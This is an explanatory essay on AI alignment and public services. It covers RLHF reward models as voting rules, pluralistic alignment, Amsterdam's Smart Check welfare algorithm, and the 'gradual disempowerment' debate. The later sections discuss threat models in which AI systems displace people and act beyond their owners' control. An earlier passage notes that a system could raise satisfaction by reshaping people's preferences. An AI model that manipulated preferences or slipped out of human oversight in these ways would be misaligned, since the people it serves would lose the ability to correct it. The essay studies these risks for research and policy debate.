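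### What people choose and what they need

Even when people do respond, their choices may be a poor guide to their needs. Many methods that learn from behaviour assume that people choose better options more often, with a probability proportional to exp(β × worth), where β measures how reliably they choose. Suppose a patient attends one in five of her physiotherapy sessions. With β set to 1, the estimated worth of attending is about 1.4 lower than that of staying at home, since ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4. A program that acted on this estimate would stop offering her sessions, even if she missed them because she couldn't afford the bus. It would then be treating poverty as a preference, much as the hospital software treated low spending as a sign of good health.

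Adding bus fares to the model would fix this case. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. The same choices even fit the absurd theory that people are trying to get what they least want. Designers therefore have to add assumptions that don't come from behaviour, even for a program that defers to human choices.

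Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally to treating preferences as the target. Drawing on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, they point out that people's preferences adapt to what is available. Someone who has had too few hours of care for years may say the hours are enough. A program could try to work out what she would want if she were better informed, but she may know all the facts and still have learned to expect little. There is also a danger that a program optimising her current preferences will change them. For example, if managers judged a care service by its satisfaction scores, the service could raise its scores by teaching people to ask for less.

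These assumptions are common in the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 research papers, found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. Assistance games also assume that a person has a utility function, and the machine is unsure only which one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes this from being unsure whether she has one at all. A parent who has to choose between heating and a school trip may have no exchange rate between them for the machine to discover.

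Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a machine instead follow the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what people want, helps them think through hard choices without deciding for them, and refuses to harm others. The researchers argue that current training already works partly this way, because the people who rate a model's answers judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless, not whether they personally like them. They accept that a simple score based on preferences can be good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries.

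Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that Russell and other supporters of the preference approach had already identified many of these problems. Those supporters can argue with good reason for better models of preferences instead, because a preference belongs to the person affected, while other people write the standards for a role. James Griffin's scholars, who valued a larger library over exercise equipment, would have reason to fear an assistant that followed somebody else's idea of their good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also admit that they can't say definitively what a good assistant must do.

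*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that a machine should attend to a person's condition as well as her preferences, because her condition helps determine whether she needs help now. This proposal comes closest to a machine that looks for needs. But the machine would have to watch people closely, and an agency that monitors bank accounts for signs of hardship can use the same data to refuse claims.

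An office could limit the damage from each approach by guaranteeing everyone enough for food, rent and basic care, whether or not they asked or replied. The program would use people's answers to decide anything above that minimum. A claimant who had learned to ask for little would still get the minimum, and one who preferred books to exercise equipment could get books. Someone would still have to set the minimum, and claimants and taxpayers are unlikely to agree on it.

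## Whose values should a system follow when people are divided?

Language model developers face the same kind of disagreement as a benefits office, but on a larger scale, because they train one model on the judgements of many people with different values. Their training method settles these disagreements by a voting rule, though few of the people who supply the judgements know this.

### How a reward model counts votes

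Raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model* to score any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The scores usually follow the same choice rule as in the physiotherapy example, so a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability e^A / (e^A + e^B), where A and B are the scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73 per cent of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the raters' choices. Under this formula, each answer has one true score, and disagreement between raters is treated as random error.

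Suppose a benefits office has money for either shorter forms or interpreters, and asks 100 claimants to choose. Sixty read the forms easily and mildly prefer shorter ones, which are worth 1 to each of them. The other 40 can't claim without an interpreter, which is worth 10 to each. Shorter forms win 60 to 40, and the reward model scores them about 0.41 higher (the logarithm of 60/40). But interpreters are worth 400 in total, and shorter forms are worth 60.

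The votes would have been the same if interpreters had been worth only 1.2 to each of the 40. The total would then have been 48, and shorter forms would have been the better choice. A program given only the votes can't tell these two situations apart, and asking more people wouldn't help. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that no method that learns only from comparisons can always work out which option is worth more on average.

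*Hidden context* is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the languages she speaks. In one example, a company trains a chatbot on feedback from students applying to college, most of them from high-income families. These students would rather not read about Pell Grants, the American government's aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who depend on the grants.

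### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the training ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This matches majority voting when there are two options, but can give a different result when there are three or more.

Suppose the office adds evening hours as a third option. The 60 rank shorter forms first, interpreters second and evening hours last. The 40 rank interpreters first, evening hours second and shorter forms last.

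| Option | Wins against shorter forms | Wins against interpreters | Wins against evenings | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter forms | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Interpreters | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Evening opening | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Interpreters now come first, although they still lose to shorter forms by 60 to 40 in a direct comparison. The office changed the winner by adding an option that nobody ranks first. The result of training therefore depends partly on which answers the developers show raters.

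The rule also rewards lying. If the 60 pretend to prefer evenings to interpreters, the counts become 60 per cent for shorter forms, 50 for evenings and 40 for interpreters, and the 60 get what they want.

The Borda count does little harm when raters disagree in the same way about every option, for example because they are all a bit careless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, its ranking then matches the order of the options' average worth. The Borda count goes wrong when one option, such as an interpreter, matters enormously to a few people.

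They propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, so that developers can at least see the disagreement. They tested it on a mixture of judgements from raters who looked for helpful answers and raters who looked for harmless ones. In one version, the answers explained 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in scores when the researchers used each kind of judgement separately, but only 53 per cent when they combined them. This drop let them detect the mixture without labels showing what each rater was looking for.

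The researchers then judged each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that some raters would reject. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time, while the best cautious model did so 13 per cent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by only two points. But the method can't show who disagrees or why. The benefits office would learn that its claimants disagree about interpreters, but it would still have to ask the 40.

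### Other ways to combine judgements

The office could ask people how much each option is worth to them and add up the answers. If everyone is honest, shorter forms lose by 400 to 60. If the 60 people who want shorter forms realise how the answers are used and each claim that shorter forms are worth 20, shorter forms win by 1,200 to 400. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

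Another approach is to protect whichever group does worst. The helpline's developers, for example, could have judged each speech recogniser by how well it worked for its worst-served callers. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts raters into groups by their patterns of choice, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the language model to raise the lowest group's score. In tests, this raised the rate at which minority groups preferred the model's answers by more than 33 per cent, without making the majority's results worse. However, the groups were artificial and the models were small.

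Suppose the office can split its budget, and each group's benefit is proportional to the share spent on it. Under this rule, the office would spend only an eleventh of the money on interpreters, because the lowest benefit is highest when each of the 40 benefits as much as each of the 60, about 0.91. The total benefit is then 91, compared with 400 if all the money went on interpreters.

This happens because the rule counts only what people gain from this one decision. If it also counted the benefits that the 60 already receive, worth 20 to each of them, the 40, who receive nothing, would be worst off whatever the office did, and the whole budget would go to interpreters. Anyone who wants to protect the worst-off has to say what counts as being worst off and which groups to compare. If two of the 100 claimants need a sign-language interpreter, a program that sorts claimants into two groups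 will put those two with people who don't need one.

A system can also give different groups different answers. A chatbot can explain the same form in Polish to one person and in simple English to another, and neither loses anything. But a system can't give each group its own version of a single budget. To tailor its answers, it must learn which group a person belongs to, and guessing from her name or dialect may bring in the prejudices that language models have shown towards dialect. Some answers shouldn't differ between groups. Residents on both banks of the river town, for example, should get the same figures for the council's spending.

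Finally, a system can present a range of views. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Someone still has to decide which opinions fall within the window, and presenting a range of views doesn't settle practical decisions, such as what an office should buy.

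Recent measurements suggest that current models don't do this very well. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. Depending on the model, the answers covered an average of 35 to 41 per cent of the distinct viewpoints. Full coverage isn't necessarily desirable, since some viewpoints rest on false claims and long answers are tiring, but models could cover many more viewpoints without reaching it.

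Part of the reason may be the answers that raters choose between. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If both answers express the same values, a rater who holds different ones can't vote for them under any voting rule. The researchers got better results when they first prompted a model to write deliberately different answers.

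### Asking the public for principles

Before training a model, developers can also ask the public how it should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to produce a version based on public input. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, used an online platform called Polis to vote on statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

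Polis sorts voters into groups by how they vote, and in this case it found two. The team favoured statements that both groups supported, much as X's Community Notes favours notes that both camps find helpful. A statement's score is roughly the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. A statement backed by 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other scores 27 per cent, while one backed by 65 per cent of each scores 42 per cent.

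Voting on one statement at a time can show agreement that comparisons miss. Most of the 60 claimants who prefer shorter forms probably have nothing against interpreters. If all 40 who prefer interpreters, and 80 per cent of the 60, agreed that the office should provide them, the statement would score 80 per cent, even though interpreters lost the direct vote.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, including disability.

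The two groups disagreed on some statements, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither entered the constitution, because each had the support of only one side. The method therefore found what Americans share but gave the model no guidance on their main disagreement. Anthropic's staff also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. The company treated the public model as research, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability from this experiment to the constitution for Claude 3.

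OpenAI did something similar in 2025. It surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they mostly agreed with its rules for its models, and changed some rules where they disagreed. In both cases the company chose whom to ask and which answers to adopt.

### The Habermas Machine

People may also change their minds once they hear each other's reasons, which a vote on fixed statements can't capture. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to help groups do this and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political decisions get their legitimacy from free discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. It works in small groups, usually of five:

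1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the whole group.
3. A reward model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A program combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and shows the group the winner.
5. People write criticisms, and the system uses them to produce a revised statement.

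Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one keeps each person's ranking separate until a voting rule that the researchers chose openly combines them.

The studies involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so a skilled facilitator might have done better. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the discussions. The revised statements also gave critics in the minority more weight than their share of the group.

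The system does not check facts or keep people to the subject, and participants never talk to each other directly. Small groups can also leave people out. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of the population, 77 per cent of randomly chosen groups of five will include none of its members (0.95⁵). Agreement on a statement may not settle what to do. All 100 claimants might endorse "the office should be easier to deal with", but the office would still have to choose between forms and interpreters.

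### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system and to consult the people it would affect. When residents apply for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home without warning, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to replace the caseworker's first screening, aiming for fewer investigations and more of them justified. The city expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by journalists from three organisations.

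The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations and tested it for bias. For this, officials had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of three measures for the first version:

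| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who got a flag | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looked unfair to Dutch applicants by the first measure and to non-Dutch applicants by the other two. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested the caseworkers, who more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

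The developers then reweighted the past cases used in training. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases where the applicant had made serious errors and more to the rest, and they did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap in the first measure grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

The city's data protection officer, a commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a group of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others who advised the city, did not. Its members first heard of the plan in autumn 2021. Their comments led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to remove age. In March 2022 they asked the city to stop the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications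 were fraudulent.

The city went ahead with a pilot in the spring and summer of 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than the old process and was no better at picking the right ones. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged more people because its threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The threshold would have been easy to correct, but nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed.

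The comparison with caseworkers is somewhat uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have prevented the city from comparing the model and the caseworkers on the same cases.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

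The people involved mostly accept these findings but disagree about what they mean. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a choice, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions had been biased in its own tests. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser who had supported the project, said that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

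Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, wasn't surprised. She agreed that the old system discriminated and said that the council had always said so. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the idea was bad however well it was carried out, because nobody can predict how a citizen will behave from other people's past. He also doubted that evening out the results for one division would protect people affected by two, such as migrant women. Berkers compared the algorithm with the caseworkers, while de Zwart compared it with not profiling applicants at all, so no bias test could have settled their dispute. Amnesty International (2023) partly supports de Zwart, arguing that a system free of bias is almost impossible to build in practice.

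The city abolished the Participation Council soon afterwards. In its decision of 24 January 2024, it gave as its reason an evaluation that had found the arrangement was not working properly, and didn't mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Until a replacement was ready, the city would consult organisations that represent claimants. The rules for a later advisory council bar former members of the Participation Council from joining (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). This may be an ordinary rule to bring in new people, but it also excludes those who had spent six months learning how the algorithm worked.

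### Public registers

Dutch authorities publish descriptions of their algorithms in public registers, partly so that citizens can check on them. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks it as out of use, but the rest of the entry dates from before the pilot results. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and is better than staff at spotting applications to investigate. Officials last changed the page in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot contradicted both claims.

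A register entry can also be accurate but reveal little. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The register lists 18 algorithms in use, including Avola, a program that applies the welfare rules and advises caseworkers on who qualifies. Avola's entry says that the city assessed the program's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not what it found. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment. In answer to a question about error rates, the city had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

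The eight participants worked for the city, for the ombudsman who handles complaints against it, or for campaign groups. One of the ombudsman's staff said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". Another noticed that the only human connection on the researchers' map of the system was between citizen and caseworker. A campaigner pointed out that the register emphasizes that the caseworker has the final say but can't show whether she has time to disagree with the program. The study was small and included no claimants, but auditors in Rotterdam had already concluded that it was unclear who that city's register was for.

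Registers may do more good inside the government. de Troya and colleagues cite research that found they have a "disciplinary effect", because an office that must fill in an entry has to find out which algorithms it uses and what could go wrong. Critics quoted in the study want registers to serve ombudsmen, regulators and journalists, who can use technical detail on a claimant's behalf. The entries would then need to include assessments, error rates and pilot results.

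### When people get a say

A register entry usually appears after an agency has decided to build something. Consultation in Amsterdam also came late. The city had worked on Smart Check for about two years before the Participation Council saw the plan. Elected city council members heard of it in the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing them rather than asking them.

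The city's own account, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, presents the Participation Council as an example of good practice that gave "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm. The council did get age removed from the algorithm, but the account omits that it wanted the project to end. The same guidelines tell officials to be clear from the start about what citizens can influence, and distinguish taking part in the design of a system from taking part in the decision to have one.

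Ji argues that much of the power over such decisions lies in the early steps, when somebody decides to use predicted cost as a measure of need or a score as a measure of merit. In the benefits office example, whoever limited claimants to a choice between shorter forms and interpreters held that power. The 40 might have asked for staff who spoke their language, and all 100 might have asked for higher benefits.

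Van der Vliet and other advocates in Amsterdam had different priorities. They wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to report every small change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. A city that consults people at that stage has to be willing to spend the money on something other than the project it had in mind. IJmker and a colleague had wondered whether Smart Check's budget could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

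## What would happen if whole institutions ran without people?

Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check because it still had caseworkers and because the official in charge had to answer to an elected council. A city that had dismissed its caseworkers years earlier would have found it much harder to stop using such a system. Some researchers have the same worry about whole economies and states. They ask what would keep governments and companies serving people if machines did nearly all the work, even if each machine did its job well.

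### An old fear

The fear of losing control of technology is much older than AI. In the 1950s the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that "technique" had come to rule modern life and now developed only by its own laws. By technique he meant every rational, efficient method, including administration and advertising as well as machines. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, traced this belief through two centuries of writing and admitted that it looks "patently bizarre", since machines have no will.

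Winner's own explanation is *reverse adaptation*, in which people in large organisations adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. After the moon landings, for example, NASA looked for new missions to justify keeping its teams and equipment together. Power companies advertised electrical appliances while warning of an energy crisis. A South African who keeps funeral money out of her bank account to satisfy the deposit check is also adapting to a system that was supposed to serve her.

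Talk of runaway technology can also hide the people in charge. Winner quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, who objected that men may be captives, "but only of other men". He also rejects the excuse of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who partly blamed technology for the crimes of the Nazi regime. The organisations in Winner's book are full of people who think and act, and some of them could have refused to go along. A newer argument is about what happens when those people are gone.

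### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any machine trying to seize power. They say institutions serve people because people can vote, choose what to buy and leave a job, and because institutions need human work. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has a reason to keep them healthy and teach them to read.

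AI would weaken the second reason wherever it did the work better or more cheaply. A manager who kept people on anyway would lose business to one who didn't, so the change could happen even if most managers disliked it. Voting and buying would then have less influence too, because people without wages have less to spend and a strike has no effect when nobody needs the strikers' work.

One of their examples is a state that lives mainly on taxes on AI profits instead of on its citizens' labour. To use invented figures, suppose a state collects 100 billion dollars a year, 70 billion from workers and 30 billion from company profits. If a tenth of the workers stopped work for a year, it would lose about 7 billion. If 95 billion came from the profits of AI companies and 5 billion from workers, the same strike would cost it half a billion, while a single company that paid a fifth of the profit tax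 could cost it 19 billion by leaving. Ministers would have good reason to listen to that company first, and little financial reason to educate children who would never earn a taxable wage. Citizens could still vote, but AI would also give the government new ways to influence what they think.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies replacing workers would resist government efforts to protect jobs by spending some of their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, and that each success would bring them more money for the next attempt. Staff at a benefits office can correct its software if they react in time, but here the people who need to react would meanwhile be losing their power. The researchers think the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction, because people need a great deal of land, energy and food that the economy could put to other uses.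 They don't think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would prevent this, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

Needing people's labour is only part of why states serve them. Governments spend heavily on pensioners and on people too disabled to work, partly because these people and their families vote and partly because workers expect to grow old. Oil states offer a rough test of how much the need for labour matters, since they can live on income that takes few workers to produce. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it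 found oil and has remained one. The comparison is limited because even an oil state needs police officers, soldiers and clerks, and automated systems would replace them too if whole institutions ran without people.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He points out that every feedback loop in their scenario makes matters worse. He expects other loops to slow AI down, because people who lose their jobs or freedoms tend to organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

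Jedlička also imagines a conflict between people whose incomes depend on AI and people who have lost their jobs to it, a new social division like the one industrialisation created between workers and employers. He doubts that the change would be uniform. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's ruling party controls its economy more tightly, so each may adopt AI at a different speed. If enough people believe that AI is about to replace them, they may also force governments to limit it first, which would keep the prediction from coming true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of a technology rather than its arrival.

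His examples are better evidence that people resist automation than that they can reverse it. The looms stayed, and he accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on AI while the studios still needed writers to make programmes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. A general strike loses most of its force as machines go from doing a tenth of the work to nine tenths, so resistance has to come early to succeed.

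Jedlička says that the 2025 paper barely discusses conflict and assumes that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. His criticism makes the outcome less certain, but he doesn't claim that people would win. He thinks some futures may still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at.

### Who would own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that if machines earn nothing either, all income goes to the people who own capital, such as data centres and company shares. If machines did earn wages, competition from cheap copies might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them. Competition doesn't require machines to own anything either, since an investor can let an AI system manage her money without supervision and still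 keep the profit.

On this view, a few people would become extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole would not lose control. The notes include a guess that, if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, humanity as a whole losing control would be about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which Kulveit and colleagues cite, replies with a historical example. The industrial revolution created new kinds of capital, especially factories, that earned far more than land and were easier to expand, so industrialists soon overtook landowners. Suppose a landowner starts with 100 and earns 2 per cent a year, while a factory owner starts with 10 and earns 8 per cent. After about 40 years they are equally rich. The landowner has more than doubled his wealth, but his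 share of their combined wealth has fallen from 91 per cent to half, and it keeps falling.

Today's shareholders could lose influence in the same way, but the factory owners were people, so the comparison doesn't show that shareholders would lose it to machines. For that to happen, machines would have to either own property themselves or manage it for owners who no longer understood what was done in their name. The second seems more likely, since many savers already don't know what their pension fund buys.

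For a claimant with no wage and no shares, it may make little difference whether a few hundred owners or a network of machines ends up in charge, but the remedies differ. Taxing the owners or sharing out their capital could fix the problem if they were in charge, but would do much less if they had lost control too.

The dispute assumes that wages almost disappear. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* argues that labour's share of income falls to practically zero only under extreme conditions, for example if machines can perfectly replace people in every task. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that the share falls towards zero in all the standard economic models once automation is advanced enough. Both can be right, since they disagree mainly about how far automation will go. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require the share to fall to almost zero. If it fell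 from 60 to 30 per cent, a strike would still hurt the state, but only about half as much.

### What organisations are doing now

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, organisations should already feel pressure to remove people, and some do. American states are buying AI to avoid penalties for food stamp errors, and Kela is buying a system that would automate most of its decisions. Neither the states nor Kela has competitors, so the pressure comes from budgets rather than a market.

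Some companies have shifted work from people to automated systems and then partly or fully reversed the change. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company started hiring people again. That year the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision when the staff's union challenged it.

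Even where AI does much of the work, people may still have to check it. A 2026 study of 802 software developers reported that their output rose with AI assistance, while review remained a human task. If reviewers work no faster than before, they become a bottleneck, and managers have to hire more of them, accept the delay or let code through unchecked. Only the last option would bring the institution closer to running without people.

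Public agencies have also gone back to people, as Michigan did after claimants sued and Amsterdam did after its pilot.

These reversals show that organisations also face pressure to bring people back, but they are weaker evidence about the future. In most of them the software did the job badly, and somebody with power objected, whether a customer, a union, a court or a politician. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when the software is better than the staff and the objectors are weaker. It would be stronger evidence against their view if an organisation brought people back even though the software was cheaper and just as good.

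### What would settle it

Job losses alone would not confirm the thesis that the less institutions need people, the less they respond to them. Kela pays child benefit without any caseworker, and parents are no worse served. Researchers can observe several things that bear on whether the thesis is true.

| What to watch | Supports the thesis | Weakens the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending | States that rely less on taxing work cut schools and health care for people without jobs | They keep up the spending for decades |
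| Competition | Firms that keep human reviewers lose customers to firms with more errors and lower prices | Customers or regulators make the cheaper firms restore review |
| Ownership | Owners cannot explain or change what their AI managers do | Owners replace AI managers that act against their wishes |
| Mistakes | Agencies take longer to correct errors after they dismiss staff | They correct errors as quickly as before |

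The last row would be the easiest to measure, but a slow correction does not by itself show that people have lost control. Elected ministers were in charge in both Australia and the UK, yet Robodebt continued through years of criticism while HMRC changed its child benefit checks within weeks. Researchers would have to compare the same agency before and after it lost its staff, and account for the budget cuts that often accompany automation.
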